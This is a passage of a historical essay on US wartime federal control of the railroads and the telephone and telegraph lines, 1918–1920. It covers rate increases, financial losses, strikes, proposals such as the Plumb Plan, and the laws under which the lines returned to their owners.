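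Burns's later account gives the increase as 25 percent in the South and West and 40 percent in the East, whereas McAdoo reported a national average of 25 percent. The eastern figure may combine McAdoo's increase with the 15 percent that the commission had already allowed eastern lines on many rates. Together, the two would raise those rates by almost 44 percent (1.15 × 1.25 = 1.4375). The figure may instead come from the increase of August 1920, after the companies had taken the railroads back. *R. R. Rates to Go Up Tonight*, a newspaper report apparently from that month, gives freight increases of up to 40 percent.

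The wage increases were retroactive to 1 January 1918, but the new fares started on 10 June and the new freight rates on 25 June. The government therefore paid higher wages for almost six months in which it charged the old rates. The rate increases were worth $800 million to $900 million a year, so starting them in January would have brought in over $300 million more in 1918. An early official figure for that year's loss, after payments to the owners, was $226 million, so the delay alone could explain the loss. But avoiding the delay would have meant raising rates before anyone knew how much wages would rise.

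McAdoo granted the shop workers' July raise without increasing rates again to pay for it. In September he still assumed that the new rates would roughly cover the higher costs, though he called this "more or less conjectural." Early in 1919, officials expected that another six months at the new rates would make up the 1918 loss.

Instead, traffic fell that winter while wages stayed high. Hines could have raised rates again by order, but he did not change them for the rest of federal operation. The public was already angry about the cost of living, and he feared higher freight charges would raise the price of almost everything else. His decision moved the cost from shippers and passengers to taxpayers.

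### What the railroads cost the Treasury

The railroads cost the government between $1.1 billion and $2.4 billion, depending on what one counts. The most useful estimate comes from James Davis, who was still settling the accounts as Director General under President Calvin Coolidge. According to Time, he reported that expenses exceeded receipts by $1,123.5 million over the 26 months of federal operation.

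Those expenses must include the payments to the owners, because the railroads generally took in more than they spent on running the trains. At $900 million a year, the owners were due about $1.95 billion for the 26 months of federal control. The railroads' operating income covered about $830 million of that, and taxpayers paid the rest.

Davis listed two other amounts. The first was $536 million for the six months after the return, when the government still guaranteed the companies' earnings. Including it brings the total to $1.66 billion, a reasonable figure for the cost of the takeover and its aftermath. This total overstates the loss under federal operation, however, because the companies were running the trains in those six months. The second amount was $768 million that the companies claimed for neglected upkeep. Adding it gives $2.43 billion, which is too high because the companies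 settled for far less than they claimed.

Claussen's encyclopedia article *Railroad Administration, U.S* gives government spending as $1.12 billion "in all", mostly on improvements and equipment. This is almost exactly Davis's figure for the deficit, so Claussen may have mislabeled the deficit, or the two totals may be similar by coincidence. Sunday Magazine's *McAdoo Talks of the Railways* puts spending on improvements at about $600 million in 1918 alone, up to the armistice. Most of that money was not lost, because the companies kept the improvements and owed the government for them.

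Estimates made soon after federal operation ended are less reliable than Davis's. The statistics in *Railway earnings in 1919*, for example, leave out companies' pending claims for more than the standard return, so the government's loss could still grow as it settled them.

If the 1918 loss was about $226 million, the remaining fourteen months of federal control cost roughly $900 million, or $770 million a year. A second rate increase as large as McAdoo's, starting in January 1919, would have covered that loss if freight and passenger traffic had not fallen.

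### Telephone and telegraph charges

Vail feared that the government takeover would prevent AT&T from raising the money it needed to expand. Newcomb Carlton of Western Union told him the takeover was his "salvation", because the government could raise AT&T's rates and find it new capital. Janson and Yoo think Carlton turned out to be right.

Burleson's first increase applied to new subscribers. On 28 August 1918, four weeks after taking over the telephone lines, he let companies charge for installing a telephone. The fee was $5 for service costing up to $2 a month, $10 for service costing between $2 and $4, and $15 for anything more expensive. For a customer on a $2 line, the fee equaled two and a half months' rent.

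Burleson said the connection fee would save labor and materials for the war, and AT&T's Kingsbury later agreed that its main purpose was to discourage new orders. But AT&T had wanted such a charge for years. A week after the armistice, Burleson cut the fee to $3.50 and kept it as a normal business charge based on the average cost of connecting a customer. Koons, his first assistant, also defended it as fair to subscribers who did not move, since they had been helping to pay for businesses that moved often.

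In December, after persistent lobbying by Vail, Burleson approved a 20 percent increase in long-distance rates, to start on 21 January 1919. It was worth about $10 million to AT&T. He also introduced a standard national schedule, with calls at half price from 8:30 p.m. to midnight and quarter price from midnight to 4:30 a.m. A telephone company has to build enough lines for its busiest hour, so moving calls to the night lets it carry more calls on the same equipment.

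The last telephone increases were in local rates. Burleson approved them on 19 March 1919, on the recommendation of the industry executives on his operating board. Janson and Yoo report that the telephone increases totaled roughly $50 million, presumably per year. Telegraph rates rose 20 percent that spring. The public was furious, partly because supporters of public ownership had argued that a telephone system that did not need to make a profit would charge less.

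### Strikes on the wires

Burleson wanted much less to do with unions than McAdoo did. Before the takeover, he told a House committee that telephone and telegraph employees "should not be affiliated with any outside organization". In October 1918 he denied rumors that the government wanted them to join unions and promised to treat union and nonunion employees alike.

The previous month, he had appointed a committee to study their pay and working conditions. Its members were Bethell and MacKinnon for the companies, Julia O'Connor for the unionized telephone workers, and two government officials. Janson and Yoo see the committee as an attempt to buy time.

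In April 1919 telephone operators went on strike across much of New England. Burleson announced that strikes by people working for the government were "not permissible" and that he could not grant raises just because employees demanded them. He telegraphed Wilson that giving in would be "a fatal mistake" and lead to more strikes.

Postmaster General Burleson's claim that striking telephone operators worked for the government was awkward, because he had left them under company officers, with pay and terms set by the companies.

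Burleson's argument about cost was better. He calculated that giving every operator in the country what the union wanted in Boston would cost the Bell companies almost $40 million a year and the independents almost $12 million. That would have used up the whole $50 million from the higher telephone rates. But he applied a big-city demand to small towns where wages were lower, so his estimate was probably too high. The New England operators went back to work within a week, after winning a raise.

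Telegraphers went on strike on 11 June, although Congress had authorized the takeover the previous summer partly to prevent a telegraph strike. Joseph Hayes, president of the Association of Western Union Employees, told Congress that under Burleson his members had lost time and a half on Sundays and that their largest raises had shrunk from 15 percent to 10. Hayes did not represent the strikers. Western Union had encouraged his association as an alternative to the Commercial Telegraphers' Union, which called the strike.

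### The states go to court

State commissions regulated telephone rates in 45 states, and most calls never crossed a state line. When Burleson raised rates on his own authority, state officials sued. Janson and Yoo report that the officials won injunctions in ten states, blocking about $16 million of the increases.

North Dakota was fighting a similar case over McAdoo's railroad rates. Its supreme court had ordered the Northern Pacific Railway to charge the lower state rates for journeys within the state. The states relied on a clause in both the Federal Control Act and the July 1918 resolution that left their "lawful police regulations" in force. State officials argued that these regulations included limits on what a railroad or telephone company could charge.

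On 2 June 1919 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the federal government in both disputes. In *Northern Pacific Railway Co. v. North Dakota*, it upheld the president's power to set railroad rates within a state. In *Dakota Central Telephone Co. v. South Dakota*, it held that the war power also covered local telephone rates, and it refused to read an exception for the states into the July resolution. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented in the telephone case without giving reasons.

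The rulings made financial sense, whatever the merits of the states' legal argument. The Treasury had promised to cover the owners' income, so if a state held its rates down, taxpayers elsewhere would have paid part of its residents' telephone bills. But the telephone ruling came too late to help much, because Burleson had less than two months left to collect the higher rates.

### Did federal management cause the losses?

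Private managers did no better at the same rates when they took the railroads back. The $536 million guarantee came to about $89 million a month, compared with an average of $43 million a month under federal operation. It also exceeded the standard return for half a year, which suggests that the railroads as a group were not covering their running costs. In August 1920 the Interstate Commerce Commission gave them the large rate increase that Hines had refused to order.

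This comparison is a little unfair to the companies. They had inherited Hines's labor agreements, a new federal labor board had just awarded railroad workers another raise, and a guaranteed income gave managers little reason to save money. But losses at the same rates were larger after the federal managers left, so it is hard to argue that replacing them would have fixed the problem.

Street railways offer another comparison because Wilson had left them out of the takeover. Agreements with cities limited many of them to a nickel fare, whatever their wages and materials cost. By 1919 so many had gone bankrupt that Wilson appointed a commission to study the industry. That April, Burleson claimed that the telegraph rate increase was no greater than other utilities had generally needed to avoid "financial collapse". He was defending an unpopular decision and didn't list any companies, but the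 street railways support his point.

Critics had a better case over wages. Some increase was unavoidable, since war factories were hiring and railroad workers had threatened to strike before the government took over. But McAdoo chose the size of the July raise, and Hines chose to sign the national agreements. Neither had shareholders to answer to, and both had good political reasons to keep the unions happy. A private manager might have held out for a smaller raise, though that might have led to a wartime strike. The average freight car also did less work in 1919 than in 1917, which made each ton more expensive to move.

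The Railroad Administration could raise rates whenever it chose, so slow regulators were not to blame for its losses in 1919. The government chose to let rates lag behind costs that year and so to lose money, which was defensible if the aim was to slow inflation.

The government lost much less on the telephone and telegraph lines. Janson and Yoo report that its final payments to all the companies came to just over $13 million, with about $9.3 million going to AT&T in a settlement and about $4 million to the telegraph companies and independents. AT&T had originally claimed $13.4 million, equal to about 4 percent of the Bell System's yearly telephone revenue.

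Kingsbury's explanation to Congress for the loss in 1919 was that the government "could not get the rates up as soon as the expenses went up." When a congressman asked if that was the whole story, Kingsbury said it practically was. AT&T's payroll had grown from $110 million in 1915 to $175 million in 1919, partly because wages had risen by about half. Copper cost twice as much in 1917 as in 1914. AT&T was paying close to 7 percent to borrow, about two percentage points more than before the war, and each new telephone required about $150 of investment.

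He had reasons to tell the story this way, since AT&T wanted to keep the higher rates after it got its lines back, and blaming bad management would have meant blaming AT&T's own executives, who had been running the system. But his figures fit the timing. The rate increases were worth $50 million a year, or a little over $4 million a month, so starting them all about three months earlier would have covered AT&T's entire claim. The size of the claim also depended on the disputed depreciation rate in Burleson's contract.

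Kingsbury's one criticism of federal operation was that the owners, had they stayed in charge, would have been "diligently at work" on rates the whole time. That may be true, but they would have had to persuade dozens of state commissions one by one, whereas Burleson gave them a national increase by signing an order.

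## The proposals to keep federal operation

In December 1918, a month after the armistice, McAdoo asked Congress to let the government keep the railroads until January 1924. The same month, Representative John Moon introduced a resolution to start buying the telephone lines, as Burleson wanted. In February 1919, the railroad unions proposed the Plumb Plan, under which the government would buy the railroads and lease them to a corporation whose workers and managers would elect most of the directors.

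### Five more years for the railroads

McAdoo asked for about three more years of federal operation than Wilson thought the law allowed. McAdoo considered the existing limit, 21 months after the peace treaty took effect, too short to improve the railroads or to find out how unified control worked in peacetime.

In a January interview that Sunday Magazine quotes, he described the problem as mainly financial. During the fighting he could order improvements by citing the "necessity of war". After the armistice he needed the companies' cooperation, and a company had little reason to borrow for a shared terminal that might help its rivals once competition resumed. Even if every company agreed, 21 months was not long enough to plan and carry out improvements to the whole system.

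Dixon thought McAdoo's real reason for proposing a five-year extension was to test unified control under normal conditions, so the country could choose a permanent policy intelligently. The only evidence came from a year of war traffic that had begun in the worst winter in railroad history. An extension would also keep the question out of the 1920 election, reassure employees who did not know who they would be working for, and let the railroads borrow on the government's credit. Dixon opposed the extension, but he conceded that five years would have been long enough to force through shared projects that executives' "jealousy or indifference" would otherwise hold up.

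His objections mostly concerned the effect of those years on the companies. Each would keep collecting its standard return however badly its line performed, so nobody would have much reason to be efficient. Cars would be scattered across the country and employees would lose their attachment to a particular railroad. McAdoo's test, which was meant to help decide whether to return the railroads to their owners, might therefore have made it impossible to restore the separate systems.

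The companies would also have owed the government a large sum for improvements, which at the 1918 pace would have cost at least $3 billion over five years, more than three times the industry's yearly standard return. Dixon thought the companies could not have carried such a debt individually, and that the obvious alternative would have been a government purchase. He called the proposal "too definite a bid for Government ownership", whether or not McAdoo intended it that way.

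McAdoo apparently did not want the extension to lead to government ownership. According to the headline on his January interview, he expected it to result in private ownership. This answers the charge that he had a hidden motive, but not Dixon's point about debt, because the debt would have grown whatever McAdoo wanted.

The companies wanted their railroads back soon, but not immediately, and on new terms. In March, Howard Elliott, president of the Northern Pacific, called for an early return and laws that would make private operation successful, according to The Sunday Oregonian's *Operation of Railroads Is Costly* (1919). The Association of Railway Executives, which represented nearly all the managements, wanted Congress to require rates high enough to cover expenses and a fair return on the property.

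Business customers took a similar view. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had supported the takeover in 1917, but now wanted the companies to resume operation as soon as Congress could pass new legislation. It would accept longer federal control only if that clearly proved impossible in the time allowed. The Interstate Commerce Commission took no side in its 1918 annual report, but later concluded that government ownership or operation "would not be wise or best at this time".

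Hines took up the proposal when he became Director General in January. He telegraphed the regional directors that McAdoo's policies were his own, according to the newspaper report *Director Favors Federal Control*. Unless Congress promptly passed new railroad laws, he wanted either a five-year extension or an early return. His testimony of 3 to 6 February fills the 134 pages of the Senate Interstate Commerce Committee's *Extension of tenure of Government control of railroads* (1919).

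The threat of an early return gave McAdoo some leverage, because the companies did not want the railroads back at existing rates with wartime wages to pay. It also showed that the two sides largely agreed on the need for legislation, though they disagreed about whether Congress needed five years to write it. Congress did not need that long. A joint committee had already collected evidence on railroad policy, including government ownership, in 1916 and 1917, and Congress finished a law about fourteen months after McAdoo made his proposal. His arguments about investment and a peacetime test were stronger, but Congress held hearings on the extension and did not pass it.

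### The Plumb Plan

Glenn Plumb, a Chicago lawyer who represented the four brotherhoods, proposed that the government own the railroads and contract with the people who worked on them to manage them. His plan was a version of government ownership with private management under contract, which was on Judson's 1914 list of possible arrangements. Plumb did not want government officials to run the railroads, and Dixon reports that Plumb thought government operation was sure to fail in a democracy.

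Plumb presented the plan to the Senate in February 1919, and Representative Thetus Sims introduced it as a bill on 2 August. The Commoner (1919), William Jennings Bryan's newspaper, printed much of the text. An appraisal board would work out how much the owners had actually invested by comparing the original cost of the lines with the cost of rebuilding them, less wear. Owners could ask a court to review the award. The Treasury would pay them in cash or, if they agreed, in government bonds.

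To retire the bonds, the government would put 1 percent of their value into a fund every year, from railroad revenue or, failing that, from the Treasury. At that rate alone repayment would take a century. But if the fund also kept the interest on bonds it had bought back, and the bonds paid 4 percent, the time would be

ln(1 + 0.04 ÷ 0.01) ÷ ln(1.04) ≈ 41 years

After that, railroad customers would no longer have to pay for the purchase.

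A new National Railways Operating Corporation, with no shareholders, would lease the lines and run them as one system. Ordinary employees would elect five of its fifteen directors, and operating officials another five. The president would appoint the remaining five with the Senate's consent, no more than three of them from one party. Employees and officials could recall the directors they had elected. The Interstate Commerce Commission would still control rates. A town that taxed itself to pay for a new line could require the government to build it.

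The corporation would split any surplus left after expenses and interest equally between the government and the employees. If it took in $5 billion and had $200 million left over, for example, each would get $100 million. Officials would receive twice the dividend of ordinary workers. If the government's half came to more than 5 percent of revenue, or $250 million in this example, the commission would have to cut rates enough to absorb the excess.

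Supporters expected this to benefit customers as well as workers. Frank Morrison, secretary of the American Federation of Labor, told a House committee on 6 August that private managers had used the railroads as "financial footballs". He argued that the public was paying dividends on "watered" stock, meaning shares issued for more than the property behind them was worth. Buying the railroads for what their owners had actually invested would end those payments and lower the cost of living.

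Warren Stone, head of the locomotive engineers' brotherhood, argued that workers could not get ahead by winning raises because employers took the money back through higher prices, according to the Morning Oregonian's *Labor's Rail Bill Has Firm Backing* (1919). He told the committee, "We exist under government, but by industry we live," and said workers needed a share in running industry.

The unions campaigned through the Plumb Plan League, with Samuel Gompers, president of the federation, as its honorary president. The newspaper report *Rail Chiefs for U. S. Ownership* describes a strike as their last resort. At the hearing Stone denied threatening a strike and said he did not believe any union would strike simply to force the plan through. If Congress rejected the plan, labor would try to build enough support to change Congress's mind.

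### Who would pay for higher wages?

The Harvard Crimson's *The Plumb Plan* (1919) objected that railroad employees would set their own pay and taxpayers would cover it. The plan did contain some protection against this. Boards with equal numbers of officials and workers would handle pay disputes, and appeals would go to the fifteen directors, where workers had only a third of the votes. A raise would also reduce everybody's dividend.

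But the dividend was a weak restraint. If workers in the example above won a $50 million raise, the surplus would drop to $150 million and the employees' share of it to $75 million. They would gain $50 million in wages and lose at most $25 million in dividends. Once the surplus was gone, they would lose nothing from a further raise, and customers or taxpayers would pay for all of it.

The officials' votes therefore mattered a great deal. Their double dividend gave them a reason to side with the president's appointees against a raise for ordinary workers alone, but not against a settlement that also raised their own salaries, which they and the workers could pass with ten of the fifteen votes. Some critics accepted giving ordinary workers a third of the board but objected to giving about 20,000 officials as many seats as the whole public.

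The Crimson also predicted that the political parties would compete to control the railroads and fill them with their supporters. The limit on party membership and the directors' staggered terms, which would eventually run for ten years, were reasonable safeguards against a president packing the board. They would do less to stop candidates for Congress from courting two million railroad workers.

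The price was another problem. The Crimson asked what "actual value" meant, and nobody had a good answer because the Interstate Commerce Commission was still valuing the railroads. If the appraisers found that the real investment was much less than the face value of the companies' bonds and stock, the loss would fall on current shareholders, many of whom had bought their shares long after someone else watered the stock.

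Even supporters of public ownership did not agree on a plan. In *The Dual Plan for the Ownership and Operation of Railroads*, Bryan (1919) told the House committee on 29 August that the federal and state governments should divide the railroads between them. Supporters of other plans thus lost a valuable ally, since Bryan had run for president three times as a Democrat and had been Wilson's secretary of state.

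### The charge of Sovietism

The Bolsheviks had taken power in Russia in November 1917 in the name of the soviets, or workers' and soldiers' councils. In the summer of 1919, a plan for workers to elect railroad directors was easy to attack by comparing it to the soviets. A newspaper editorial, *Delay Dangerous*, warned that unless Republicans and Democrats stood together against the Sims bill, "we shall have a soviet government as one of the very first results".

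Some statements by the plan's supporters helped its critics. Morrison told the House committee that if the plan worked on the railroads, labor would propose it for other industries. Stone said at the same hearing that organized labor might come to advocate a firing squad for some of the people responsible for profiteering.

The bill itself was much milder. The government would pay the owners, courts could review the price, the Senate would confirm a third of the directors, and a federal commission would keep its power over rates. Dixon classified the plan as a form of guild socialism, in which the public owns an industry and the people who work in it run it as trustees. He thought it "foolish" to dismiss the idea as Sovietism and said it should be judged by whether it would serve the public well.

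He doubted that it would, because the promised savings depended on close cooperation between officials and workers, excellent managers and a strong sense of public duty, and he saw little in the railroads' experience to suggest that employees would provide these. His doubt is fair, but he was judging railroad workers under arrangements that gave them no share of the surplus.

### Buying the telephone lines

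Burleson argued for buying the wires in the message he drafted for Wilson on 29 November 1918. A telephone is more useful when more people have one, so he argued that the service had to be nearly universal, like the mail, to be adequate. He quoted a saying that there was a road to every man's house and there should be a telephone in it. He added that building the missing lines would create jobs after the war.

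Burleson thought the main obstacle was the cost. He valued the Bell System's property at about $1.2 billion, the other telephone companies' at no more than $400 million and the telegraph companies' at up to $185 million. He thought the government would not have to raise the total of nearly $1.8 billion at once, because it could keep paying the companies for the use of their lines while setting money aside to buy them. He calculated that, because the government could borrow at lower rates than the companies, the savings on interest and dividends would cover the purchase in about 25 years.

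This looks optimistic for Bell. Its guaranteed interest and dividends came to $65.1 million a year, about 5.4 percent of the $1.2 billion at which Burleson valued it. Borrowing that sum at 4.25 percent, the rate on the government's latest war bonds, would have cost $51 million a year, leaving about $14 million to pay down the debt. Even if the interest saved on retired bonds also went toward the debt each year, repayment would have taken about 37 years. Burleson may have counted other profits or expected higher savings at the smaller companies. Either way, subscribers would have had to keep paying enough to cover the old interest and dividends until the debt was gone, so the purchase would not have made calls cheaper for a long time.

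Moon, a Tennessee Democrat who chaired the House committee on the Post Office, introduced his resolution on 13 December. It directed the Postmaster General to negotiate contracts to buy "any or all telephone lines", subject to congressional approval. The timing was awkward because Burleson approved the 20 percent increase in long-distance rates on the same day.

The committee, which had started with a proposal to buy the telephones, held hearings in January 1919 and reported on the 29th. According to Janson and Yoo, many members wanted a longer extension of government control, but the majority thought the lines should go back to their owners on 31 December 1919. This was only a partial defeat for Burleson, because a fixed date at the end of the year might have given him some extra time. His existing power was due to end with the peace treaty, which Wilson then expected within months.

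State regulators also resisted the idea of running telephones like the mail. Carl Jackson, Wisconsin's chief regulator, told Congress that summer that a uniform "postage-stamp rate" for the whole country was "unthinkable", because service cost more in cities than in the countryside. By then Burleson had stopped asking Congress to buy the lines and was asking it only to let the private companies merge. The Navy's separate attempt to keep control of radio also failed.

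### How much support did the proposals have?

Railroad workers were by far the largest organized group behind any of these proposals. Railroad Workers United, a present-day advocacy group, reports that 306,720 of 308,186 workers who voted in a referendum wanted to keep government control. The group misdates the railroads' return by more than a year, so its history should be treated with some caution. If the count is right, the voters were almost unanimous but made up only about 15 percent of the two million railroad employees.

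The campaign for the Plumb Plan claimed much larger numbers. Stone told Congress that he spoke for two million railroad men, joined by 3.5 million from the American Federation of Labor, while *Rail Chiefs for U. S. Ownership* gives eight million supporters. Some railroad unions already belonged to the federation, so even Stone's total probably counted many workers twice. The figures also count union members, whose leaders had endorsed the plan on their behalf. The Plumb Plan League's *Labor's Plan for Government Ownership and Democracy* (1919) says the federation approved the principle of government ownership and instructed its executive committee to cooperate with the railroad unions, which is less specific than endorsing the whole bill.

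Outside the unions, the League claimed support from several farmers' organizations. The Public Ownership League of America, which promoted public utilities, sent its president to testify for national ownership, as its *Extension of Government Control of Railroads* records. Congress also received petitions from people with no obvious connection to the railroads. For February, the Congressional Record (1919) lists one from Ford County, Kansas, for five more years of government control, and another from citizens of Lancaster, Pennsylvania, for national ownership. Dixon therefore exaggerated when he wrote that McAdoo's proposal had no popular support, although a few petitions cannot show that it had much.

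By autumn many supporters were asking for less. The Farmers' National Council wanted only two more years of government control, as did a division of railroad telegraphers on the Northern Pacific, whose petition appears in the Congressional Record for that November. The telegraphers also protested a proposed ban on railroad strikes, so they may have wanted to stay under government control partly to avoid the bill that would return them to the companies.

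Burleson had no comparable movement behind him. Some members of Moon's committee sympathized, but the telephone companies, the state regulators and much of his own workforce did not. Joseph Hayes, head of the company-backed association of Western Union employees, told Congress that his members, "unlike the railroad workers, are very much committed to private control". Hayes had reason to please the company, but the rival union, which went on strike that June, did not support Burleson either. Railroad workers wanted to keep the gains they had made under McAdoo, which were much larger than those telegraphers had made under Burleson.

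Congress came closest to testing these proposals on 21 February 1920, when the House voted 250 to 150 for the final version of the law returning the railroads, according to Voteview's *66th Congress > House > Vote 164* (1920). The 150 opponents did not all support McAdoo's extension or the Plumb Plan. A member could want the railroads returned to the companies but object to the law's labor provisions or to the income it promised the owners.

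## How the lines were returned

By the spring of 1919, Wilson had promised to return both the telephone lines and the railroads. The terms were still disputed, above all whether the companies could go on charging enough to cover wartime wages. Congress settled the terms for the telephone lines in a short law that July, but did not settle them for the railroads until February 1920.

### The telephone and telegraph lines

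AT&T wanted the government to keep its lines for a while longer. In February 1919 Harry Thayer, an AT&T vice president, sent the heads of the Bell companies a letter in Vail's name, which Federal Communications Commission staff later collected. Some Bell people thought that longer federal control would lead to government ownership, but according to the letter, Vail was urging an extension to prevent that. He wanted Congress to pass a law first, because otherwise the companies would get back their lines with much higher costs and with rates that the states might cancel. He also thought he had more leverage while the government still held the property, because the question would become abstract once the lines were returned.

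Burleson acted before Congress passed the law Vail wanted. According to an Associated Press report reprinted in *Government Returning Telegraph and Telephone Lines to Owners, April 29, 1919* (2019), Wilson had approved Burleson's recommendation to return the telephone and telegraph lines once Congress passed any necessary legislation. The ocean cables were to go back immediately, and Burleson hoped to finish returning them by 10 May.

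The Republicans had won both houses of Congress in November 1918, and the new Congress met on 19 May. That day, members introduced three measures on returning the wires. Vail and George Robinson, who was now president of the independents' trade association, timed a joint letter to arrive the same day. They asked for a quick return but warned that higher wages alone were costing the telephone companies more than $20 million a year. If Congress did nothing about revenue, they wrote, service might get so bad that some places would turn to public ownership.

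The letter contained no specific remedy, although Vail had sent a draft bill to AT&T's executive committee two weeks earlier. He told the Bell presidents to get the letter into their local papers and to keep any discussion just as general.

Burleson himself recommended returning the wires in 1919, so Janson and Yoo's description of him as fighting in vain to keep them fits his position in 1918 better. In a letter of 22 May, he asked only that Congress legislate before the lines went back. He wanted the Interstate Commerce Commission to approve mergers and to set telephone rates high enough for a reasonable return. The commission would also have to approve changes in pay scales and adjust rates at the same time to cover them. Congress put none of this in the July law, but it gave the railroads something quite similar the next year.

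### The hearings and the July law

A Senate committee held a hearing on 29 May, and a House committee under John Esch, a Wisconsin Republican, held hearings on four days between 30 May and 5 June. Almost every witness wanted the lines returned. Kingsbury spoke for the Bell System and F. B. MacKinnon for the independents. Carl Jackson, the Wisconsin regulator, and Joseph Hayes, of the Western Union employees' association, agreed with them. Even Burleson's first assistant, John Koons, did not object. J. A. Pratt, representing Wisconsin telephone companies, complained that the Post Office had done more than anything in twelve years to weaken public faith in regulation.

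The companies disagreed with many of the regulators over what should happen to Burleson's rates. Kingsbury wanted Congress to keep the new rates in force until each state commission had time to review them. He testified that federal operation had added $22.6 million a year to the Bell System's wages and $23.75 million to its revenue, which left almost nothing for the higher cost of materials and borrowing. His revenue figure is about half the $50 million usually given for Burleson's increases, possibly because he left out increases that courts had blocked or that had not yet taken effect.

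Representative Edward Denison asked what power Congress would have over local telephone rates after the war. Kingsbury replied, "The war has not ceased, legally." This answer was convenient for his company, which wanted its property back because the fighting had stopped.

On 2 June the Supreme Court upheld Burleson's rates. Three days later he told the companies to manage their own lines and his operating board to dissolve by 14 June. The rates and the compensation contracts stayed in force, so for the last eight weeks of federal control the government still guaranteed the companies' income, although it no longer directed them even formally.

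On 6 June Vail and MacKinnon telegraphed every state commission to ask for help. Their bill would return the lines on 30 June and keep Burleson's rates for up to a year, unless a commission changed them sooner. Kingsbury had the Bell companies send someone to call on each commission, and within a week he reported that "a great majority" had replied favorably.

The replies in the Federal Communications Commission's collection are mixed. Connecticut, Montana and Wyoming were willing to keep the rates for the time being. Georgia and Ohio would not commit themselves, and the chairman in Alabama was opposed. New Hampshire agreed on condition that the companies would have to prove the rates reasonable.

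Charles Hill, a New York commission chairman, made the best case against the bill. He wrote that more than 80 percent of the companies' revenue came from business within a single state, and that Burleson had set his rates in a hurry, largely on the advice of the companies' officials. Before the takeover, New York had been preparing to seek lower telephone rates in New York City. If Congress made the federal rates legal, the public would have to prove them too high, and the companies could delay any reduction in court for years.

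The companies wanted to keep the rates for up to a year, while a Bell lawyer had heard that the head of the state commissioners' association was considering 60 or 90 days. The final law kept the rates for up to four months unless a state authority changed them earlier. By Kingsbury's figures, four months of the increases were worth about $8 million to the Bell System, compared with almost $24 million for a full year. The difference was smaller in practice, because some commissions would have left the rates alone anyway.

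Both houses agreed on the text on 27 June, and Wilson signed it on 11 July. It required the lines to be returned to their owners at midnight on the last day of the month in which he signed, so federal control ended on 31 July.

Wilson approved the return in April and the companies asked for it in May, both before the Supreme Court ruling that made the higher rates safe. These dates do not support the later claim by the Federal Communications Commission's staff that the return "was engineered" soon after the ruling. The companies did work hard to keep the higher rates in place temporarily.

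### A railroad law from Congress

Wilson gave Congress much less guidance on the railroads. In his annual message of December 1918, he called them his greatest concern and admitted, "I have no confident judgment of my own." He listed three possibilities: a return to the old system, full government control with ownership if necessary, or private management under stronger and more unified regulation. He ruled out only an unmodified return to the old system. In May 1919 he told the new Congress in a message from Paris that the railroads would go back to their owners at the end of the year, but he still did not propose a plan.

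The work fell to the Republican chairmen of the two commerce committees, Esch in the House and Albert Cummins of Iowa in the Senate. Financial History reports that hearings on rival bills continued throughout 1919. The unions wanted the Plumb Plan. An association of investors in railroad securities, led by the banker S. Davies Warfield, wanted Congress to set a minimum percentage return by law and require the most profitable lines to give up part of any earnings above it. Cummins adopted much of the investors' proposal, while Esch preferred to build on existing regulation.

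| | Cummins's Senate bill | Esch's House bill | Final act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates | Fixed percentage return, with part of high earnings taken | No fixed percentage | 5.5 percent target for two years, with part of high earnings taken |
| Mergers | Compulsory after seven years | Voluntary | Official plan, but voluntary |
| Labor disputes | Federal decisions and a ban on strikes | Voluntary boards | Federal decisions, no ban on strikes |

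The House passed Esch's bill on 17 November by 203 votes to 159, and the Senate passed Cummins's on 20 December by 46 to 30. The bills differed too much to reconcile by New Year. On 24 December Wilson proclaimed that the railroads would return to their owners at one minute past midnight on 1 March 1920, which gave negotiators from the two houses another two months.

The House and Senate negotiators dropped the strike ban and the compulsory mergers, the parts of the Senate bill that unions and many railroads most disliked, and kept its rule on earnings. The House accepted the compromise on 21 February, and the Senate accepted it two days later by 47 votes to 17. The railroad unions asked Wilson for a veto, but he signed the bill on 28 February. The railroads returned to their owners on 1 March, the same day the law took effect. The reference article *Transportation Act of 1920* puts the return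 three months earlier, apparently because it confuses Wilson's announcement with the return itself.

### The six-month guarantee

The *Transportation Act of 1920* ended federal control of the railroads but preserved the president's power to impose it in wartime. A president in a later war could therefore seize the railroads under the same 1916 army appropriations act.

The companies were taking back lines that did not cover their costs at existing rates, so Congress guaranteed their income until 1 September. A company that accepted the terms in writing by 15 March would receive at least half of its yearly federal compensation for the six months. A railroad with yearly compensation of $13 million was guaranteed $6.5 million. If it earned only $2 million, the Treasury paid the other $4.5 million, and if it earned $8 million, it generally had to hand over the extra $1.5 million.

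Managers might have tried to do several years' repairs in those six months at the Treasury's expense, so Congress had the Interstate Commerce Commission limit how much maintenance spending could count toward what the Treasury owed the railroads. Congress also barred any rate cut before 1 September without the commission's approval, because taxpayers would have covered the lost revenue.

Congress also let railroads that owed the government for wartime improvements repay the debt over ten years at 6 percent interest. The government could subtract what it owed a railroad from that debt, but only after leaving the railroad working capital of at least one twenty-fourth of its 1919 operating expenses, or about two weeks' worth. A separate $300 million fund provided new loans at 6 percent for up to five years. The commission had to find that the borrower could probably repay, which ruled out some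 of the railroads that most needed the money.

### The 5.5 percent rule and recapture

The guarantee and the fair-return rule were separate provisions, though later accounts sometimes treat them as the same. Under the guarantee, which lasted only six months, the Treasury paid each company a sum based on its past income. The fair-return rule required the Interstate Commerce Commission to set rates so that the railroads as a group, either nationally or within each region, would earn "as nearly as may be" a fair return on the value of their property. For the first two years, Congress defined this as 5.5 percent and let the commission add half a percentage point for improvements. The money was to come from customers, and nobody had to make up the difference if too few of them shipped freight.

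Railroads competing for the same freight had to charge about the same for it, so rates high enough to sustain a weak line would give a strong one large profits. An average return of 5.5 percent could therefore include very different returns for individual railroads. Congress gave this as its reason for the provision that became known as recapture, which required any railroad earning more than 6 percent on the value of its property to put half of the excess into its own reserve and pay the other half to the commission.

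Suppose a region has two railroads, each worth $100 million. The strong one earns $9 million and the weak one $2 million. Together they earn $11 million on $200 million, which is exactly 5.5 percent, so the commission has met its target even though the weak line is struggling. The strong line then owes:

*excess = $9 million − (6% × $100 million) = $3 million*

*payment to the commission = $3 million ÷ 2 = $1.5 million*

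The other $1.5 million goes into the strong line's reserve. The company can draw on it to pay dividends, interest or rent on leased lines, only in years when the company earns less than 6 percent. Once the reserve reaches 5 percent of the property's value, here $5 million, the company can spend its half of any further excess as it likes. At $1.5 million a year, the reserve would reach that level in the fourth year.

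The commission could use recaptured money, including the strong line's $1.5 million, only to make loans at 6 percent or to buy equipment and lease it to railroads. It could not give the money to the weak line. Borrowers again had to appear able to repay, and a railroad earning 2 percent on its property could not easily afford a 6 percent loan. Recapture therefore limited strong railroads' profits more effectively than it rescued weak railroads.

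### Mergers, minimum rates and state rates

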